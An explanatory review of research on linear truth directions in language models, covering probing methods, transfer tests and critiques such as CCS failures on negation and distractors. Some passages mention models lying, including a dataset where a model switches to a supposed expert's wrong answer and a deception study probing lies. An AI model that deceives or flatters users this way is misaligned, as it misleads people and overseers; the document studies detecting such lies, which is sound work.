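# Linear truth directions in language models: what generalization tests have shown

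## What a truth direction is and how researchers look for one

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry much information about the sentence. Researchers can collect the activations for, say, a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, and treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Several research groups have found that the true and false points lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary. A truth direction points from the false side to the true side. If it were reliable enough, people could use it to detect when a model outputs a false statement even though its activations for that statement lie on the false side.

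Burns, Ye and colleagues began the search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looking for a truth direction without any truth labels. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on activations for sentences labelled true or false. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues found directions and pushed a model's activations along them to make its answers more truthful.

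### How a statement becomes a list of numbers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of processing steps, the layers. The software first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and gives each token a starting vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Every layer then does two things. An operation known as attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the result. Both add their output to what was already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, a token's vector after layer $\ell$ is

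$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. This running total is the residual stream. An activation, in most work on truth directions, is a snapshot of it for one token at one layer. In OPT-6.7b, one of the models that Azaria and Mitchell studied, a snapshot holds 4,096 numbers.

The snapshot should come from the last token of the statement, because information in these models flows only forward, as *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains. When a model processes "The earth is round", the vector for "The" contains nothing about the earth or its shape. Only the vector for the last token has received information from all the words, so if the model computes whether the whole statement is true, the result should be there.

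An experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) supports this. They gave a model a prompt ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and a request to label it TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far each swap moved the model towards TRUE. Swaps at the statement's last word and its full stop had a marked effect, so they recorded activations at the full stop.

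Researchers choose the layer by trial. Early layers process the words themselves, and the last layer mostly prepares the next token. Azaria and Mitchell tried five of the 32 layers in OPT-6.7b and got their best average accuracy, 71%, at layer 20, compared with 64% at the last layer. Some researchers also use more than the final token. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations over all tokens of the text they were judging, and chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B after comparing the alternatives. Such tuning is reasonable, but if researchers choose a layer because probes did well there, it will look a little better than it is until they test it on fresh data.

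### Three ways to find the direction

A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activation alone. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls probing a prominent way to study language models and lists among its criticisms that it is correlational. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector, which is the candidate direction.

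A probe more complex than a weighted sum may compute the property itself from other information in the activations, so Barez and colleagues advise researchers to prefer simple probes. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, so their result is evidence that activations contain information about truth, but not that this information lies along a straight line. The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions, also has known exceptions. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the days of the week form a circle.

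The standard way to set the weights is logistic regression. For an activation $x$, the probe outputs

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any score into a number between 0 and 1, to be read as the probability that the statement is true. With labels $y = 1$ for true and $y = 0$ for false, a computer adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-[\,y \log p(x) + (1-y)\log(1-p(x))\,]$, a penalty that grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong.

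The difference-in-means probe (or mass-mean probe) needs no such fitting. Its direction is just the average true activation minus the average false one:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

A toy case with two-number activations shows how it works. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | true | (4, 1) | 4 |
| Oslo is in Norway | true | (5, 3) | 9 |
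| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (3, 2) | 2 |
| Lima is in Norway | false | (1, 0) | −6 |
| Oslo is in Egypt | false | (2, 2) | −1 |
| Cairo is in Peru | false | (0, 1) | −8 |

The true activations average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so $\theta$ = (3, 1). The probe scores a statement by subtracting the overall average, (2.5, 1.5), from its activation, multiplying the result by $\theta$ number by number, and adding the products. For a new statement with activation (4, 0), the subtraction gives (1.5, −1.5) and the score is 3 × 1.5 + 1 × (−1.5) = 3. Since $\sigma(3)$ is about 0.95, the probe classifies the statement as true.

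Marks and Tegmark argue for using the difference in means because of how logistic regression handles other features. Suppose another feature, such as the size of the city, also varies in the data, and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt its weights away from that feature to separate the training examples more cleanly, so they no longer point along the direction in which the model represents truth. The difference in means does not tilt in this way. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark restore the tilt for classification only, by scoring with $\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activation's numbers vary together within each class.

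Both methods need someone to say which statements are true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, does without. It starts from yes-no questions and turns each into a pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" ($x^{+}$) and one in "No" ($x^{-}$). Exactly one of them is right. The obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. They then fit a probe of the form $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ to minimise, averaged over all pairs, the sum of two terms:

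$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\,\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x^{+}),\; p(x^{-})\,\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe could minimise it by outputting 0.5 for everything. The confidence term penalises that answer by 0.25 per pair. A probe that outputs 0 for everything has no confidence penalty, but its consistency penalty is 1 per pair. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for a pair has no consistency penalty and a confidence penalty of 0.01.

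Reversing all of a probe's verdicts leaves the loss unchanged, so neither term determines which end of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and reported the more accurate one. On ten datasets, averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. That is a respectable result for a method with no labels, but it depends on truth being the main thing that differs between the "Yes" and "No" versions once the effect of the word itself is removed.

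### Measuring success

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe puts on the correct side of its cut-off. With equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50%. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and ranking every false statement above every true one gives 0.

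Accuracy and AUROC can disagree when a probe is tested on a new dataset. Suppose the toy probe is tested on four statements about animals, with the true ones at (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the false ones at (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The true statements score −2 and −4, and the false ones score −8 and −11. Because all four scores are negative, the probe labels every statement false, and its accuracy is 50%. The AUROC is still 1, because both true statements score higher than both false ones. The direction still separates true statements from false ones, but the cut-off of zero is too high for this dataset.

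A probe's transfer is how well it classifies a dataset other than the one it was trained on, and most of the argument over truth directions depends on it. The alternative to training on one dataset is joint training, which fits a single probe to several datasets at once.

Researchers also compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which doesn't require classifying any statements. The cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$ is $u \cdot v$ divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. A difference-in-means probe trained on the four animal statements has the direction (2, 0.5), and its cosine similarity with (3, 1) is 0.997.

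Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, where almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues note that this has already weakened some published claims about perpendicular concepts. In the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically around 0.01 in magnitude, so a similarity of 0.2 is far more overlap than random directions usually have.

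A further trouble is that the data may hardly vary along most of those dimensions. Ying and colleagues put the effective number for their data below 100. They therefore use a weighted version,

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^{T}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^{T}\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^{T}\Sigma v}}$$

in which $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data, so that dimensions along which nothing varies count for little. Across their pairs of datasets this number accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, and ordinary cosine similarity for 56%. A low ordinary cosine is thus weak evidence that two probes respond to different things.

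### Three meanings of "truth"

A probe's success can depend on how researchers define what they are looking for. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations distinguished white pieces from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "mine" from "yours" with 99% accuracy. A similar mismatch can arise at least as easily with "truth", because researchers use the word for three different things.

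Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean the truth or falsehood of a statement in the input. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false regardless of who wrote it or why. They explicitly exclude question-and-answer text, and they don't count following instructions as truth. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies "Paris is in Egypt", the sentence is still false even though the model followed the instruction.

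"Truth" can also mean the correctness of an answer, especially the model's own. Li and colleagues trained their probes on questions paired with ready-made answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They then compared the probes' accuracy with how often the model, LLaMA-7B, produced correct answers, and found a gap of 40%. They take this to suggest that the model has information it does not put into its answers. They may be right, but judging a finished answer is also easier than writing one, and a probe would be right half the time by guessing.

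Honesty is different again, because it depends on whether a model's output matches what it holds to be true. A model that gives the wrong date because it is mistaken is still honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy from honesty by first checking whether a model answers related questions consistently. It treats a consistent answer as the model's belief and counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts that belief. Ying and colleagues built a similar dataset. They asked a model science questions, asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured some answer, and marked as lies the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer. Philosophers disagree about whether "belief" is the right word for a program, but the measurement can be made without settling that question.

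A probe trained on one of these meanings may or may not work for another.

### Four claims of rising strength

"Models have a truth direction" can mean any of the following.

1. Within one dataset, a linear probe can read out which statements are true.
2. The same direction also works on other datasets.
3. The model uses the direction when it produces its output.
4. One direction serves every kind of truth.

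Reading out truth within a single dataset is the easiest result to get and the weakest evidence for a truth direction. A linear probe with 4,096 weights, trained on a thousand statements, can fit almost any labelling of them, including a random one, so researchers have to test it on statements it wasn't trained on. Even if it classifies those correctly, it may be relying on a confound, a feature that happens to correlate with truth in that dataset.

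A probe's transfer to new datasets rules out some confounds. Levinstein and Herrmann found that early probes failed to transfer to sentences containing "not". In *Rift* (2026), a study of deception, a logistic regression probe trained on lies in any one of three subject areas detected lies in the other two with an AUROC of 1. But the paper warns that all the lies shared a template, which the probe may have learned. Transfer is therefore weak evidence unless the datasets differ in form as well as topic.

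To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene on its activations, because activations can contain information that no later layer uses. They can delete the direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, and see whether the output changes. In the toy example, deletion removes the part of (1.5, −1.5) that lies along (3, 1) and leaves (0.6, −1.8), which scores 0. Barez and colleagues point out that both tests can mislead. Deletion may change nothing because the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere, and steering may work because it disturbs several features at once.

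The broadest claim is that a single direction represents every kind of truth, across geography, arithmetic, fiction and ethics, and for both statements in the input and the model's own honesty. Showing that a model uses a truth direction does not establish this, because the model could use one direction for city facts and another for sums. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a similar requirement, uniformity, as one of four standards an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. The others are accuracy, use, and coherence, which means that the verdicts on a statement, its negation and its paraphrases are consistent. All four are matters of degree, but Herrmann and Levinstein are fairly strict about uniformity. If a model stored truth along a single line but reversed which end meant true from one subject to the next, they would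 count that as two different codes.

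## The view that large models represent factual truth along one direction

*The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark, makes the strongest case for a single truth direction. The 2023 abstract said that language models linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements. At that point, Marks and Tegmark had studied two models, LLaMA-13B and Llama-2-13B, each with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). For the 2024 revision, they compared Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, found that probes transferred better in the larger ones, and limited the claim to sufficiently large models. All these models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

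### Statements nobody should argue about

Earlier researchers had trained probes on harder material. Li and colleagues used questions written to mislead, Burns and colleagues used prompts with a complicated and inconsistent structure, and some of Azaria and Mitchell's statements were confusing. If a probe fails on such data, it is hard to tell whether the model has no truth direction, lacks the fact, or processes an ambiguous sentence in a way that doesn't match the label. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote statements that were uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough for their models to handle.

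| Dataset | Statements | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | The city of Baghdad is in China | false |
| Negated cities | 1,496 | The city of Baghdad is not in China | true |
| Translations | 354 | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" | false |
| Negated translations | 354 | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" | true |
| Larger than | 1,980 | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four | true |
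| Smaller than | 1,980 | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four | false |

Marks and Tegmark put much of their work into removing shortcuts. For the city statements, they kept only cities with more than 500,000 people and dropped city-states and names shared by two cities. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a probe couldn't do well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words with more than one good English equivalent.

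The number comparisons use only fifty-one to ninety-nine, without multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. They exclude small numbers because LLaMA-13B represents size on an uneven scale, with one and ten much further apart than fifty and sixty, and this variation would have obscured everything else in the plots.

They also joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" set, each half is independently true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time. As harder tests, they added three messier datasets from other researchers: claims about companies, facts of many kinds, and general claims written by an older language model. They did not want to train on the last dataset because some of its labels are debatable, such as counting "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true.

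### Where the truth value appears

Marks and Tegmark used their patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto to choose which activations to probe. Swapping activations changed the model's answer in three places. One was the city's name in early layers, where a swap replaces Chicago with Toronto before the model has processed it much. Another was the end of the whole prompt in late layers, where the activations encode the word TRUE or FALSE that the model is about to output.

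The activations that matter for truth directions are over the last word of the statement and its full stop. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, they are in roughly layers 8 to 14. Swapping these activations changes the model's answer, so Marks and Tegmark inferred that they encode whether the statement is true.

The inference is reasonable, but the swap alone can't establish it. Replacing Chicago with Toronto in a sentence about Canada makes the sentence true, but it also makes the city and the country a familiar pair. The later layers could be responding to either change. The location is also less consistent in the largest model. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B collected information at the full stop for both city statements and translations, but Llama-2-70B did so only for the city statements.

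### What the plots show

Marks and Tegmark next plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on, without using truth labels. They plotted each dataset along its first two components and coloured the points by truth. In the simple datasets, true and false statements formed separate clusters. The components computed from the city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. When they removed the top few components, a logistic regression probe could recover almost no information about truth from what was left.

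Truth dominates the plots partly because of how the data was built. If statements vary in little except their truth, truth tends to be the main source of variation. The messier company dataset instead formed three clusters, which matched its three sentence templates.

The plots also showed a problem for the idea of a single truth direction, because the datasets did not all separate along the same one. In LLaMA-13B, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the two directions were roughly opposite.

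### One feature that agrees with truth and one that reverses

Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations and favoured the third. First, the model might have no truth direction, only features, such as the size of a number, that each happen to match truth in one dataset. Second, it might represent truth separately for different kinds of statement, such as negations and comparisons. Third, it might have a general truth direction alongside such features, so that each dataset's apparent truth direction is a mixture of the two.

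Their example of such a feature is "close association", like that between Beijing and China. Adding "not" to a sentence changes whether it is true but doesn't change how closely the two are associated.

| Statement | True? | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China | yes | yes |
| Beijing is in Japan | no | no |
| Beijing is not in China | no | yes |
| Beijing is not in Japan | yes | no |

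Association agrees with truth in the first two rows and disagrees with it in the last two. Marks and Tegmark give a two-dimensional example of the consequence, with truth along (1, 1) and association along (−1, 1). Among plain statements, going from false to true also adds association, so the difference in means is (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2). Among negated statements, it removes association, so the difference is (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). These two differences are perpendicular, as in the plot, even though the truth direction is the same in both datasets.

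This is why it helps to train on statements together with their opposites. If the two datasets are balanced and equally large, the difference in means over both is the average of (0, 2) and (2, 0). The association components cancel, which leaves the truth direction, (1, 1).

If association were three times as strong, the two datasets would have directions (−2, 4) and (4, −2), with a cosine similarity of −0.8. They would be nearly opposite, like the directions for the number comparisons. At a third of the original strength, the similarity would be +0.8. The average would still be (1, 1) in both cases. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models mostly represent surface features and that larger ones add more abstract features such as truth. They interpret the rotation of the two directions from layer to layer in a similar way.

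Researchers have since found the reversal in newer models. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers two model families, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, a probe trained on statements about cities without negation scored true negated statements lower than false ones, by an average of 1.28 standard deviations in OLMo 2 and 1.43 in Apertus. Both models still contained the information needed, because other probes separated true from false perfectly. After supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), the true statements scored higher on average, by 0.69 and 3.05 standard deviations respectively. A model's training, as well as its size, can therefore determine whether a probe trained without negated statements works on them.

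Marks later argued that probes may need much more varied training data. The January 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that linear probes can often read out odd combinations of features, such as "exactly one of A and B holds", which logicians call XOR. Suppose A is "the statement is true" and B is "the statement contains *not*". If no training statement contains "not", A and the combination give every statement the same label, so a probe will learn some of each. On statements that do contain "not", the two give opposite labels. Marks concluded that researchers can't find a good direction unless their data vary in every feature that the model represents linearly, which nobody can fully arrange. Commenters replied that models probably represent such combinations much more faintly than basic features, so probes should usually still work. Probes do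 transfer to some new data, which suggests that the commenters are at least partly right.

### How well the probes transferred

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, on those statements with their negations, on "larger than" statements, and on "larger than" with "smaller than" statements. They used logistic regression, the difference in means and, for the combined sets, CCS. They then tested each probe on the datasets it had not seen.

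Their most impressive result came from probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons together, which scored above 95% on Spanish–English translations in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B with all three probing techniques. Number comparisons share no topic and hardly any words with statements about whether "silla" means "neighbor", so the probes must have learned something that true number comparisons and correct translations have in common. A control with merely likely text suggests that this is more than how probable the wording is.

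Adding opposites to the training data improved average transfer for both the city and the number probes. Most of the city probes' gain was on negated translations, and it may show little more than that the probe had now been trained on the word "not". The number probes are better evidence for the cancelling account, because adding "smaller than" statements improved transfer even though they look nothing like the rest of the test sets.

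Commenting on the replication described below, Marks wrote that adding negated statements to the training data usually made transfer to plain statements slightly worse in the 13B model. For example, a probe trained on cities alone did better on the translations than one trained on cities and their negations.

The choice of probing technique made less difference than it first appeared to. In the 2023 version, the difference-in-means probe generalised slightly better than the others on average. In the 2024 comparison, it did worse than the others in the 7B model and about as well in the two larger models. The main reason to prefer it now is how strongly its direction affects a model's output.

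Model size mattered more. On average, linear probes transferred better when they used the activations of larger models, which does not follow simply from larger models being better at judging statements. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Gemma and Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, where the smaller ones separated true from false less clearly, but it includes no large model.

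The average obscures an exception. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published accuracies of the difference-in-means probe with those of a classifier that uses only the words of each statement, without activations or knowledge of the world.

| Training data | Test data | Words only | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
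| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |

The first row supports Marks and Tegmark about as well as a single comparison can. The words-only classifier does no better than guessing, while the probe is almost perfect. In the second row, the probe does far worse on the larger model than on the smaller one. At 37% accuracy, it gets most negated statements backwards and barely beats the words-only classifier. Under the two-feature account, association still outweighs truth in a probe trained on plain city statements in the 70B model. A large model may well have a general truth direction, but a probe trained on one narrow dataset can still miss it.

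### A wider test on one 13B model

Marks and Tegmark's statements are all short and simple. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a post by mishajw (2024) on the web forum LessWrong, tested a much broader mixture on Llama-2-13b-chat, the version of the 13B model trained for conversation. Of its 18 datasets, five were based on Marks and Tegmark's, eight came from Burns and colleagues, and five were multiple-choice sets from Zou, Phan and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (2023). Many involve tasks quite unlike judging statements about geography, such as deciding whether a product review is positive. "Truth" here therefore includes the correctness of an answer, which Marks and Tegmark deliberately left out.

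The experiment crossed the 18 datasets with eight ways of fitting a linear probe and ten layers, which makes 1,440 probes. Each probe trained on 400 questions, and mishajw then tested it on every dataset, for about 25,000 tests in all. The measure of success was "recovered accuracy":

$$\text{recovered accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the transferred probe}}{\text{accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself}}$$

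with a ceiling of 100%. If the best home-trained probe reaches 90% and a visiting one reaches 81%, the visitor has recovered 90%.

Probes from the first nine layers did badly. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The best one, a difference-in-means probe from layer 21, recovered 92.8% on average. It was trained on a dataset about classifying encyclopedia entries by category. mishajw selected this probe on one portion of the data and reported its score on another, so luck in the selection should not have raised the figure much. Nearby layers and other fitting methods did almost as well.

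The 36% is harder to interpret than the 92.8%. A reader pointed out that recovered accuracy could make useless probes look good, which is a fair concern for difficult datasets. If the best home-trained probe is only 60% accurate on a two-way question, guessing at random recovers 83% of that accuracy. Guessing passes the 80% mark whenever the best probe is below 62.5%. mishajw replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible, but had not published them in the post. The best probe reached 99.3% on the "and" statements, so the measure is demanding at least there. The tests were also lenient because most of them required only that the right answer to a question score higher than the wrong one, with no fixed cut-off.

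Even on a generous measure, almost two-thirds of the probes from the later layers failed to pass 80%. According to mishajw, either other features interfere with a shared truth direction or the model represents truth in several closely related ways, and the experiment does not show which. The "and" statements were the best of the 18 training sets, and neither mishajw nor Marks had a good explanation. Marks added that the "or" statements had never transferred well to or from anything else.

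### The limits Marks and Tegmark state

Marks and Tegmark note that the 2024 results come only from the Llama-2 family and might not hold for other models. *Social Priors* (2026) reduces that concern. It fitted one direction to Qwen3-32B, a newer model from a different developer, using city statements, translations and the negations of both. It then scored 200 other statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model and got AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00. But the direction can be less useful in practice than these scores suggest. With a cut-off strict enough to pass only 1% of false statements, it typically recognised only half of the true ones.

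Marks and Tegmark also list results they could not explain. For example, the difference-in-means probe did poorly overall in the 70B model when trained on statements about cities and their negations, but did well when trained on number comparisons.

The most serious limit of these tests is that they use simple statements. Everyone who knows the facts agrees that Baghdad is not in China, so in these datasets "true" coincides with "commonly believed", "uncontroversial" and "easy to verify". There are rare exceptions, such as a sample sentence that places Sevastopol in Ukraine, which Russia disputes. A probe that responded to common belief would score just as well on every test. Distinguishing truth from common belief would require statements that are true but widely disbelieved, or false but widely accepted, and the datasets deliberately exclude these.

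## The view that probes find features that merely coincide with truth

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann based the sceptical case on the fact that true statements usually have other properties too, such as being commonly believed. A revised version of their 2023 paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024.

Levinstein and Herrmann object to the probes but leave open whether models have beliefs. Critics such as Murray Shanahan had argued that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, so they treat whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Levinstein later co-wrote *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024),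 which finds no special barrier to models representing the world if representing something means carrying information about it.

### Probes that fail on negated facts

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model with 60 layers. They used seven sets of labelled statements on subjects such as animals, inventions and chemical elements. They trained small neural networks as probes on all but one set, tested them on the one left out, and kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, although the highest figures come from a set about capitals that overlaps heavily with the one about cities.

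They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with negated company statements in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |

A probe that ignored "not" would get about 17% to 19% of the negated facts right, because it would give each one the same label as the original sentence. These probes got around 40% right, so "not" did change their scores, but far too little. Results were similar for negated company statements, with 43% to 56% accuracy before the extra training and 57% to 63% after.

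Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that coincides with truth in plain statements but not elsewhere. That conclusion is fair for these probes, but the training data made the last test harder than it looks. The data contained only 550 negated statements, compared with about 16,000 affirmative ones. It also contained the affirmative version of every test sentence, usually with the opposite label. A flexible network that has memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true may well score the negated sentence as true too. The probes were also trained on late layers, whereas Marks and Tegmark found the relevant activations in the first half of Llama-2-13B.

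Marks and Tegmark trained probes on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements about cities, and these probes classified negated statements about translations almost perfectly. Better training data can therefore fix the failure on negated statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann thought likely. Later researchers explain the failure by a second dimension, along which the positions of true and false statements are reversed when the statements are negated.

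### What probes find without labels

A CCS probe is trained without truth labels, only to give opposite scores to a statement and its negation, and it can do this without separating true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on such pairs and got losses of 0.003 to 0.013, close to the minimum of zero, but the probes' accuracy was only 50% to 57%, about what guessing would give.

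At layer 56, the probes' average output was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, though only about half of each group was true. The probes were detecting the word "not". At layer 52, they were detecting a different feature that was also unrelated to truth.

CCS is supposed to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation. After the subtraction, any weighted sum of the activations has the same average in both groups, so a linear probe should struggle to separate them. But the probes behind these figures were non-linear. They had a hidden layer of 100 units, which could pick up other differences between the groups, such as how widely the points spread. In the journal version, Levinstein and Herrmann credit Daniel Filan with pointing out that their linear probes could not separate affirmative from negated statements. The linear probes still reached a low loss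 along directions unrelated to truth. So only the non-linear probes found the word "not", but both kinds failed to find truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a low loss says little about what a probe has found. Take any yes-or-no feature $h$ of a question $q$, such as whether it mentions a fruit. Let the probe output $p(x^{+}) = h(q)$ for the "Yes" text and $p(x^{-}) = 1 - h(q)$ for the "No" text. Then

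$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\,\right]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,h(q),\; 1 - h(q)\,\}^2 = 0$$

The fruit detector has a perfect loss, and so does a detector of anything else. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such feature, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test this.

One experiment took film reviews from a dataset that Burns and colleagues had used and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods distinguished positive from negative reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50% when it was added. The simpler methods instead sorted the prompts by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed", and so did many of the 50 CCS probes,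 which differed only in their random starting weights.

It is odd that a linear CCS probe can learn a feature that depends on "Banana". The word appears in both texts of a pair, so a feature that only registered its presence would raise or lower both scores together and break the consistency condition. The probe needs a feature that reverses between the two texts, such as "either the prompt ends in *Banana* or the label is *positive*, but not both". Marks had discussed this kind of combination in his post on XORs, and the experiment suggests that Chinchilla's activations contain it strongly enough to affect the probe.

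Farquhar and colleagues also ran a more realistic test than adding random fruit names. They added a sentence to each review giving the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice, and the unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Stating the opinion once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla, but it had to be repeated several times in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. They add that the probes may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the label, without using any representation of her views.

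In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers on company texts but stayed fairly accurate on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly still predicted the right answers, so a character's implied opinion distracts probes less than a stated one.

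Burns and colleagues argued that truth is a salient feature, partly because CCS often works with very few examples. Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest, more narrowly, that the right answer was the most prominent difference in those datasets. They also found that CCS agrees with principal component analysis, which has no consistency condition, more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. The consistency condition, which was meant to pick out truth, therefore seems to have little effect on what CCS finds.

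Newer models have the same problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge political statements with two unrelated labels, for factual accuracy and political leaning. Most methods did well when prompted for leaning and badly when prompted for accuracy, because their predictions tracked leaning in both cases. Combining several predictors helped only partly.

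*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows the reverse case. It introduces a method that searches for labels that are consistent and predict one another. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and tested whether the method could recover it without supervision. It did no better than chance. Unsupervised methods can find truth when it stands out in the data, but researchers need some labels to know whether it does.

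Labels help a probe ignore random distractions, since a word that appears equally often with true and false answers doesn't improve a labelled probe's predictions. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, although they tested it on the data it was trained on. Labels from an easier task help less. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements. Like every other method they tested, it did significantly worse on their difficult datasets than on ordinary ones.

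### Why consistency cannot single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general argument against relying on consistency. For any statement $x$ and any property $Q$, such as "most people believe $x$",

$$P(x \text{ and } Q) + P(\text{not-}x \text{ or not-}Q) = 1$$

because the second expression is the exact negation of the first. If a probe gives "true and commonly believed" a probability of 0.7, it can give the opposite 0.3 and be perfectly consistent. Consistency therefore can't show whether a probe responds to truth or to truth combined with popularity.

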